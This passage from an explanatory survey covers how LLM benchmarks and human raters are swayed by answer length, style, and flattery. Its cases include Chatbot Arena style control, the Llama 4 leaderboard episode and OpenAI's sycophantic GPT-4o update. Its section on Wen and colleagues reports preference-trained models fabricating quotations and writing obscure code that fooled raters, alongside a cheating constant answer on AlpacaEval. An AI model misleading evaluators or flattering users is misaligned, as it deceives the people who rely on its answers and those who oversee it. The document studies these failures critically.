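The wordier model gained more on length-controlled AlpacaEval and less on both sets of questions with ground truth. A third model's answers grew by about 10,000 characters and its length-controlled win rate rose by 1.9 points, but on the June questions it was at least 6.5 points less accurate than the original at every stage of training. At its best, it did slightly better than the original on the August questions.

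D'Oosterlinck and colleagues offer the failure of positivity only as a possible explanation. They did not check how many of the wordy model's answers were near the baseline's length, and the two benchmarks test different things. Imitation could also matter. If the stronger model was GPT-4 Turbo, which the team used for its other training data, the model trained to imitate it would resemble both the baseline and the judge, and correcting for length would not remove any advantage from that resemblance.

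They propose prompting a model for shorter or longer answers until enough are near the baseline's length. A variant called AdapAlpaca changes the baseline instead. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026), it pairs each answer with a reference answer of similar length, so the judge compares two real answers and no regression is needed. AdapAlpaca's developers argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, much of the judge's preference for them would be reasonable, provided that the information is correct and the reader wants it.

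### A constant answer with a high score

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that giving the same response to every instruction, though it was irrelevant to all of them, achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. The best verified entry from a real model at the time had 57.5%.

Any human reader would notice this failure, so it belongs with the judge-only preferences, and a developer could catch it by reading a handful of answers. A bias towards length is harder to catch by reading because the reader may share it. The correction for length made the problem worse, adding almost ten points to the response's raw win rate of 76.9% because the response was short.

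### Length rules in newer benchmarks

Judge-scored benchmarks treat length in different ways. In the version of Arena-Hard-Auto that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2024, a judge compared answers to 500 instructions with those of an older GPT-4. They report a win rate that is not corrected for length and list the average number of tokens in a separate column. A reader can see that a model is wordy but can't tell how much this helped its score.

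OpenAI's HealthBench medical benchmarks use rubrics, which are lists of points that a good answer should cover. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system built from several cooperating models, reports that HealthBench Professional deducts $2.94 \times 10^{-5}$ from an answer's score for each character beyond 2,000, where full marks are 1. An answer of 3,000 characters therefore loses about 3% of full marks.

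This rule serves a different purpose from AlpacaEval's regression. A longer answer has more chances to cover the points on a rubric, so even a perfect grader with no preference for length would give it more credit on average. The deduction accounts for the reader's time rather than correcting a mistake by the judge, and there is no true value that its size should match.

Developers adjust their answers when a benchmark deducts points for length. The *MDIA* team told their system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and never exceed 4,000, and the average answer fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789. At those lengths, the deduction drops from 0.070 to 0.023, a gain of almost 5 points out of 100 before any change in the medical content. In the team's own data, answers of 4,000 to 5,000 characters had a mean rubric score of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for those of 2,000 to 3,000. If these means exclude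 the deduction, applying it reverses their order. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged only 0.47 because they left out content that the rubric required.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) adjusts scores for length at a rate estimated from its own experiment. The team ran two models with three prompts that asked for different amounts of detail, and found that the score rose by 0.058 per 1,000 characters. The adjustment uses this rate to lower the scores of answers longer than a reference length and raise the scores of shorter ones. The reference length is the median for ordinary answers from ten models, which was 1,151 characters for one group of questions.

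The rate is about twice the rate in HealthBench Professional. The two benchmarks have different questions and graders, so there is no reason to expect equal rates, but a model's rank may depend on who chose the rate. Measuring the slope with prompts also has the weakness seen in AlpacaEval. A model asked for more detail may add useful facts, and the adjustment then penalizes those facts too.

A length penalty based on one judge's preferences may not suit another judge. Soumik found that some judges favoured padded answers while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly disfavoured them, and advises developers to test their own judge instead of assuming the direction of its bias. If a judge already disliked long answers, a fixed deduction would penalise them twice. AlpacaEval avoids this error because it estimates the length coefficient from the verdicts of the judge in use.

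Published scores for the same benchmark do not always follow the same rule. *InclusionMed* (2026) applies HealthBench Professional's length deduction to each of a model's 4,200 grades and limits only the final average to the permitted range. An answer that earned 0.02 and lost 0.07 for length therefore counts as −0.05, whereas raising it to zero before averaging would cancel most of its penalty.

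*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model from the Korean company NAVER, gives HealthBench scores without adjusting them for length. The model scored 59.2 on HealthBench Professional, up from 42.0 for the model it was built on. On HealthBench Hard it scored 51.5, up from 23.8, and the team claims the highest "unadjusted" score among the models it compared. Part of the training used rewards from a model judge that scored answers against rubrics, so training and testing relied on the same kind of grading. Readers cannot tell from the unadjusted scores how much of the gain came from better medical advice and how much from longer answers that covered more points. They also cannot fairly compare the 59.2 with a score from a team that deducted points for length.

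### Measuring excess length directly

YapBench, a benchmark from Borisov and colleagues, measures how much a model writes when a very short answer is enough. It does not use a judge. Of its 304 prompts, 60 have no content or are too vague to act on, such as a row of dots or the word "help"; 126 ask for a single fact; and 118 ask for one line of code.

For each prompt, the team wrote the shortest answer that they considered correct, clear and sufficient. The score is the number of characters beyond it:

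$$\mathrm{YapScore}_i = \max\{0,\; L_i - B_i\}$$

where $L_i$ is the length of the model's answer to prompt $i$ and $B_i$ is the length of the minimal one. For "Who wrote 1984?", the minimal answer is "George Orwell", with 13 characters. A model that replies "1984 was written by George Orwell." uses 34 characters and scores 21. The overall index is the average of the medians for the three kinds of prompt, and lower is better.

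Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models available at the end of 2025. GPT-3.5 Turbo, first released before most of the others, had the best index, with 22.7 excess characters, compared with 86.8 for GPT-5.2. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered with one word, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added its diameter and comparisons with other planets. These additions were correct, and some readers may enjoy them. The team classed them as excess based on its own review of the prompts, not a survey of users.

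The index rose slightly with release date among the 57 models for which the team had dates, but the correlation was only 0.21. Release date therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation, and a trend that weak could easily be chance. The models' results also varied with the type of prompt. For example, GPT-5 had the lowest median on factual questions, 8.5 characters, but was not in the top ten overall.

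YapBench avoids a judge's biases by not using one, but its score doesn't measure quality. "Aldous Huxley" has 13 characters, as does "George Orwell", so a model that answered that Huxley wrote *1984* would get a perfect score of 0. Borisov and colleagues left out a correctness check because they considered the factual and coding prompts trivial for any modern chatbot. They plan to add a control set of tasks where detail helps, such as teaching or step-by-step instructions. Until then, a model could score well by being curt, or score well and still pad its answers to the open-ended requests that make up most of AlpacaEval.

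## Human votes on Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 entry

Another alternative to a model judge is human voting. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that has ranked models since 2023, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Voting prevents some of AlpacaEval's failures, since few people would vote for a constant answer that ignores their question, but it can't correct for the voters' own preferences. In August 2024 the site's operators reported that longer answers won more votes. In April 2025 Meta took second place with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for human preference and that differed from the version it released.

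A research group called LMSYS ran the site as Chatbot Arena. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

### From votes to ratings

Arena's voters ask their own questions, so they probably know better than a paid rater what they wanted from an answer. But they don't have to check whether the answer is true. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and the site reveals the names right after the vote.

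The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, the same one that reward models use. A reward model scores each answer, but here each language model gets a single rating $\beta$. The gap between two ratings determines how often one language model should beat the other.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C. Each gap in rating is then $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41. The gap between A and C is 0.81, so A should beat C 69% of the time, even if no voter has seen the two together. This lets the site rank hundreds of models when many pairs are rarely compared. For display, the site scales the ratings so that 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. On that scale, a 60% win rate is a lead of about 70 points.

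Each rating has a margin of error. In the 2024 rankings below, models share a rank if there were not enough votes to tell them apart. Arena now gives every model its own rank and shows next to it the range of ranks possible within the margins of error.

### Style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) started from two puzzles. The small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high, and Claude ranked lower than users' experience suggested. To see how much of this was due to style, the team added four terms to the regression, for answer length and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages:

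$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_s \gamma_s z_s\Big), \qquad z_s = \mathrm{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{s,A}-f_{s,B}}{f_{s,A}+f_{s,B}}\right)$$

Here $f_{s,A}$ is the amount of feature $s$ (such as the number of tokens) in model A's answer, and $\gamma_s$ is the weight of that feature in the votes. The ratings $\beta$ estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. AlpacaEval's length correction works in much the same way, but LMSYS divides the difference in each feature by the total for the two answers. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore differ by 0.02 before normalisation, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

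LMSYS fitted the regression with all four terms, with formatting alone and with length alone:

| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had about eight times the weight of lists, which had the next largest weight. If the features were normalised in the usual way, by standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes between two equally strong models. An answer with one standard deviation more lists, headers or bold text wins 51% at most.

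This preference is mild, but a model whose answers were always one unit longer than its opponents' would gain about 43 points from it. The leading models' scores were close enough for style to move some of them many places in the ranking. The table shows how the overall rank of seven models changed.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Controlling length | Controlling formatting | Controlling both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
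| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The two small models fell the most. On a subset of harder questions, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 4th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st. With both controls, Llama 3.1 405B kept its overall rank and rose one place on the harder questions, although LMSYS listed it among the models that rose substantially.

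The coefficients also show a weakness of style control. Lists had a weight of 0.111 when the regression included formatting but not length, and 0.031 once LMSYS added length. Answers with many lists tend to be long, so most of the original weight reflected length. The length term can likewise pick up the effect of completeness, because longer answers may also be more complete. Style control, like AlpacaEval's correction, therefore cannot separate useful detail from padding. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, noting that explaining the reasoning behind an answer could make it both longer and better. The group hoped to run randomised trials, which could vary length or formatting independently of everything else.

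### What the default ranking controls for in 2026

Style control began as an option, but it seems to have become the default for ordinary chat by August 2025. In the 26 August 2025 entry of its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena wrote that it was "defaulting this leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry" for models that search the web, because style had different effects there that it was still studying. This exception suggests that style control was the default elsewhere, and Arena does not announce a switch back in later entries. It publishes its text rankings both with and without style control.

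Style control appears to correct for length and markdown but not tone. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations with votes, including token and markdown counts "for style control". In the same analysis, the style weights stayed fairly stable from April to July 2025.

In May 2026 Arena added corrections for two other voter biases. It had begun turning some one-to-one chats into comparisons between two models, and in these votes people favoured the answer on the left, a bias that researchers usually look for in model judges. Voters also favoured models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to.

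In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models based on millions of its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). The reward models may learn those users' preference for longer answers unless Arena corrects for it in training.

### Meta's experimental Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025. Its leaderboard entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports. Many users assumed they could download this model, but they noticed that the released version lacked the entry's expressive, emoji-filled answers.

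LMArena then added the released version. By 11 April it ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

LMArena partly blamed Meta. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), it said that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It also said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena said it would update its policies to prevent such confusion.

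Meta's spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", as The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* reports. She described the entry as "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. But Meta had not said that the result did not apply to the downloadable model.

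LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, with the questions, answers and votes. In these, the model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Later that month, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues tested whether tone and emojis had affected the site's votes in general. They had a Gemini model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and added tone and the number of emojis to the style regression. With these additions, the experimental Maverick dropped in rank, as did Grok-3, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose.

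Emoji count had a weight of −0.004, practically zero, which suggests that the emojis themselves did not win votes. Length had a weight of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one. Chen and colleagues describe the effect of positive tone as strong, and in the raw votes very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But that figure does not control for which models wrote the answers or how long they were. Judging by the regression, length probably helped a model like the experimental Maverick more than cheerfulness did.

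A preference about tone is not always a bias either. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them, and a cheerful reply would not have done what they asked.

The experimental version of Llama 4 ranked 2nd and the downloadable version ranked 32nd, so the first rank was a poor guide to the model people could download. The gap does not show that the experimental version was worse than its rank implied. Tuning for conversation may have made it more helpful as well as wordier, and it is impossible to tell from the votes alone how much each change affected its rank. Fact-checkers could learn more from the published comparisons by marking the errors in each answer and checking whether the experimental version still won when its answer was longer and contained more errors.

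### Choosing among private variants

Developers can test unreleased models on the site under codenames. LMArena (2025) counted more than 300 of these pre-release tests by late April 2025. Willison connects this testing with the Llama 4 episode in his comments on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper that appeared a few weeks after the episode. The paper criticised undisclosed private testing, which let a company try several variants and publish only the best score. It identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. The count does not show how the variants differed or how Meta chose among them.

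*Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press article, points out that the research came from Cohere, whose competing models did not rank very high on the site. This is a reason to read the paper's interpretation with care, but it does not affect the arithmetic of picking the best of many results.

LMArena rejected the charge of unfairness, arguing that a company was not treated unfairly just because another chose to run more tests. It invited all developers to submit more models. In its current FAQ, Arena also argues that companies already test many variants internally, so testing them on the site gives the public a say in which ones go forward. Arena adds a variant's score to the public ranking only if the company decides to release the variant and it meets the site's policy.

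Picking the highest-scoring variant raises a score in two ways, and neither requires training on a single vote.

The first is luck. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model and each score has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the best of the 27 will score about 20 points above the model's true rating. More votes would remove this advantage, because the lucky copy's new votes would be no better than those of the other copies. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model has collected enough votes after release.

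The second is a real difference in what voters like, which persists when new votes are collected. Suppose the 27 variants do differ and the site measures their scores perfectly. Suppose also that differences in substance, such as accuracy, move the scores by a standard deviation of 10 points, and independent differences in style move them by 20. The combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{10^2+20^2}$, or 22.4 points, and the best of the 27 variants is expected to score about 45 points above the average one. This lead splits in proportion to the variances, 100 and 400, so about 9 points come from substance and 36 from style.

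The chosen variant is better than average in substance, but most of its lead comes from style. Choosing a variant this way is best-of-n selection, with voters in place of the reward model and whole models in place of answers. If the developers vary mainly length and tone, choosing by votes will favor mainly those traits, even if the developers don't know what voters like or intend to exploit it.

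Style control reduces this advantage only for the features it measures, so a company that picked its variant by a style-controlled score would still tend to end up with whatever tone voters preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also argued that large companies received far more of the site's data than open-source developers did, which would let them train on voters' preferences as well as choose variants that suit them.

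### Checking the votes against facts

Chatbot Arena does not check votes against a ground truth, so a vote for a confident mistake over a hesitant correct answer still counts.

In 2026 Arena began to check some of the claims in the answers. It takes a random sample of comparisons, extracts the claims that can be looked up on the web, and has a system of search agents estimate the probability that each one is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins a "factuality battle", regardless of which answer the voter preferred. A combined rating gives these results a default weight of 25% and the votes 75%. Answers with no checkable claims cannot lose a factuality battle, so admitting ignorance does not lower this part of the score.

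Arena had checked more than two million claims by the time it introduced the ranking. In ordinary chat, answers contained about five claims each, and 87% of the claims were true. Across models, vote scores and factuality scores were only weakly correlated. Arena notes that a long answer with many facts may look comprehensive and win the vote but also introduce errors.

Most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as Arena gave factuality more weight. The leaders on one measure usually do less well on another that is only weakly related to it, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that voters prefer falsehoods. The differences between companies are more informative. As the weight increased, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or held steady, Claude and Gemini models fell or held steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply.

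Arena presents the factuality check as an alternative to treating style as a stand-in for errors. It argues that good formatting can help a reader, so it is better to look for errors directly. This avoids penalizing a long answer whose extra claims are true. But the factuality ranking is still optional, and a reader has to open the filters and select it under "Corrections", according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

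The check also does not distinguish useful detail from padding. It averages over claims, so an answer with four true claims and one false one scores about 80%. If the model adds five safe facts that nobody asked for, the score rises to about 90%, even though the false claim is still there and the reader has more to read before finding it.

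## When raters approve answers that are wrong or flattering

Arena checks facts only after people have voted, and only for claims that its agents can look up. Reading questions and programming problems allow a stricter test, because researchers already know the right answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used such problems to find out whether preference training makes answers more correct or only more convincing. Raters approved more of the models' answers after this training, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. Other researchers later found serious flaws in how the team trained its models.

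There is no answer key for checking whether a response is flattering. But after OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it published an account of what its pre-launch tests had shown and what some of its testers had noticed.

### Questions with known answers

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. Of the four options for each question, Wen and colleagues kept only the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the correct choice. The programming problems came from APPS, a set of algorithm puzzles. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

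The team used PPO to further train fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B. For the reading questions, it tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and a general one, trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

The team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so it rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63) and higher than that of true correctness (0.49).

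Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the reading questions. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question, although most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew which model had written an answer.

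### Approval before and after training

Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task. The table shows how the raters' verdicts changed after training. The last row covers only the questions that both models got wrong.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
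| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row gives the study's best-known figures, a rise in false positives of 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 percentage points on APPS. In relative terms, raters approved about 60% more of the wrong answers than before.

Correctness barely moved in any of the three set-ups. With the general reward it fell by 1.8 points, and this figure makes it possible to work out where the extra approval came from. Let $a$ be the share of all answers that were wrong but approved, and $r$ the share that were correct but rejected. Then

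$$\text{error} = a + r, \qquad \text{approval} - \text{correctness} = a - r$$

The raters' error rate rose by 7.4 points. Approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8, so the gap between them widened by 11.2 points. The error rate is $a + r$ and the gap is $a - r$, where $a$ is the share of answers that were wrong but approved and $r$ is the share that were correct but rejected. So $a$ rose by 9.3 points and $r$ fell by 1.9. Nearly all of the gain in approval came from wrong answers.

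The same calculation gives a different result for the task-specific reward. If correctness did not change, wrongly approved answers rose by about 11 points and wrongly rejected ones by about 5, so the raters had also become worse at recognising correct answers. Their error rate of 58.5% was higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The false-positive figures rest on about 100 questions per set-up. If one person judged each answer, the increases are 2.7 to 3.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The increases were spread across most raters, with between 71% and 90% making more errors on the trained model's answers. The raters also tried as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

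Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness itself and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness went up, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the models' wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers more convincing.

### How the answers changed

Both the starting model and the trained one made up evidence for wrong answers, but the trained model's evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, both models chose the wrong option. The starting model argued in general terms, while the trained one gave what looked like quotations, with figures for the economic benefits to Britain and Australia. One rater agreed because of the "statement and statistics". The starting model also sometimes began by defending one option and ended by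 defending the other, which raters easily noticed. The trained model's arguments were more consistent.

The trained model's incorrect programs contained fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters found them hard to follow and relied on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The starting model's program was easier to read and passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it failed the rater's first test. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

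Wen and colleagues did not report answer lengths, so their study cannot show how much of the added approval came from length. The trained model's argument about open-access journals is the longer of the two because of its quotations, but one hand-picked example is weak evidence about the average.

The team also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, but it did no better than the raters. Probes of this kind had almost perfectly detected bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but this one was not much better than guessing on programs from the preference-trained model.

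### Objections to the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the study and found problems in its code. The most serious ones concern the reading task:

- **The policy saw only the beginning of each passage.** The code cut the text to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question.
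- **The reward models never saw the passage.** They received the question, the options and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

Under these conditions the policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues put its accuracy at about 52% before training and 50% after, the same as guessing between two options. When they reran the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

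They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1-8B, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and prompts but again shortened the passage for the policy and withheld it from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but the original fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or its prompts.

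The programming task had milder problems. The experiment's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense code, which raters would have found harder to read.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because people who judge answers in practice also have limited information. They pointed out that the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, and that Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice without mentioning the missing text.

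A reward that cannot detect errors is realistic, since reward models often have to score factual claims without a source to check them against. But a developer who wanted correct answers would not hide most of the passage from the model that has to answer. The study shows that training can produce more convincing errors when the policy cannot get the answer right. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary preference training does so when the policy could raise its reward by being right.

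The human verdicts still stand, since the raters did have the passages and approved far more wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and they reran only the version with the general reward. Their criticism also applies less to the programming result, because its reward came from running the code. But the original team built that reward to imitate the raters' simple tests, so it is not very surprising that the resulting programs passed simple tests.

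### Other comparisons of approval and accuracy

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern when it measured misleading language before and after preference training. After training, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of answers, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On a set of marketplace conversations, training also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and literally true statements that give a false impression. The increases were smaller on political questions, at 9.8% for weasel words and between 4% and 6% for the rest. Ratings and misleading language rose together, but these results do not show that the misleading language caused the higher ratings.

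People do care whether an answer is right. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) found that correctness, along with plausibility and completeness, strongly influenced which of two model-written explanations people preferred. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' findings. Their raters wanted to identify correct answers and earned more when they did, but in three minutes they could judge plausibility far more easily than correctness.

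### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on people's approval can reward misleading answers. They say this has already happened in deployed products, through feedback from users rather than paid raters. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o also involved user feedback, although the model's fault was flattery rather than factual error.

OpenAI rolled out the update to ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

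The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery.

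An invented example shows how changes that look harmless could together favor a flattering answer. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.50 higher. Adding the thumbs signal at a weight of 0.5 leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.30 − 0.25, or 0.05. Reducing the weight of the primary reward to 0.8 as well puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.25 − 0.24, or 0.01. Either change alone would have left the candid answer ahead. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

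In its earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about one answer, so it cannot show that constant praise becomes tiresome or that agreeable advice turns out badly.

### What the checks before launch found

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured flattery. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process.

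The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it.

The expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, were less positive. None explicitly named flattery as a problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

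The user test was not fully independent of the training, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also the basis of the new reward. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, training on this feedback makes the model more agreeable, which then raises its score on a test that counts the same feedback. The test also measured which of two answers people preferred and how much they used the model, but flattery could raise both of those too.

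This part of the episode closely resembles the length case, in which the same preference may enter both training and evaluation. The offline evaluations failed for a simpler reason. They did not measure flattery, and OpenAI's account contains no evidence that an automatic judge approved flattering answers. So the human and automatic checks both missed the fault, but probably not because they shared a bias towards flattery.

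Some expert testers sensed a problem, which is the clearest difference between this case and a fault that nobody can see. OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full launch, partly from user feedback. It now says that it will block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when user tests look good, and that it is adding evaluations for flattery. Its two posts are its own account of the mistake and omit the test scores and the number of users involved, so outsiders cannot check how strong the positive signals were.

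### How much people like flattery

Preference data already favoured agreement before this episode. Sharma and colleagues found that raters in an Anthropic dataset were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising for such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful (summarised in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

Experiments with users partly support this. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality than other answers, both in imagined situations and in live conversations. They also trusted the flattering model more.

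*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an objective one and two flattering ones. The ordinary assistant had the highest average satisfaction and trust, so adding flattery brought no gain on either. The objective assistant averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, against the ordinary assistant's 4.41, and 3.73 for trust, against 4.26. Its users were also more likely to become less confident, which may be good if their confidence was misplaced. A developer who selected models by satisfaction would still reject the objective assistant.

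Extreme flattery can make an answer seem less warm. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate answers that ranged from critical to excessively flattering. Warmth ratings generally peaked in the middle, at answers that supported the user but stayed somewhat balanced, and in most conditions fell when the answers became flattering.

These studies suggest that people reward moderate agreement more reliably than open flattery. In the paired tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose flattering answers only about half the time, while model judges chose them far more often. But the human raters were reading answers to other people's questions, so the praise may have swayed them less than it would the person receiving it.

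Even if people most approve of moderate agreement, a reward model trained on their approval could still push a language model past that point. Users rarely see extreme flattery in ordinary answers, so the feedback contains few examples of them rejecting it. The reward model may therefore keep giving higher scores for more agreement, much as reward models have turned a mild preference for length into a strong one. OpenAI has not said whether this happened with GPT-4o.

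### Why length is easier to detect

A computer can count the tokens in an answer even if no one has judged the answer or knows whether it is right. Singhal and colleagues could therefore see that training had lengthened the answers without having to judge the extra text. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena could then include length in a regression to estimate how much it influenced the verdicts.

Praise is flattery when it is undeserved, so "Your plan is sound" flatters a user only if the plan is bad. Counting compliments or classifying tone, as Chen and colleagues did for Arena's votes, doesn't separate flattery from deserved praise. It also misses answers that politely leave out a serious objection. Correcting for flattery therefore requires judging the user's plan, and a judge that favours agreement may judge it wrongly. Flattering answers may also be longer, in which case correcting for length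 changes the amount of flattery too.

Raters can help detect flattery if developers ask them about it directly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had people rate chatbots for uncritical agreement, excessive deference and excitement instead of asking which they preferred. They scored the chatbots designed to be sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher. Milder flattery is presumably harder to recognise, but a similar questionnaire might have helped OpenAI's testers quantify their impression that something was "slightly off".

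Asking a better question does not solve persuasive errors. Wen and colleagues had already asked their raters directly whether each answer was correct, and paid them more for getting it right. A developer also cannot adjust for persuasiveness as for length, because the harmful kind makes wrong answers look right, and measuring it requires knowing which answers are wrong. That knowledge came from people who had time to read the whole passage in the reading task, and from official tests more demanding than the ones the raters wrote in the programming task.

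## What happens when length is penalised

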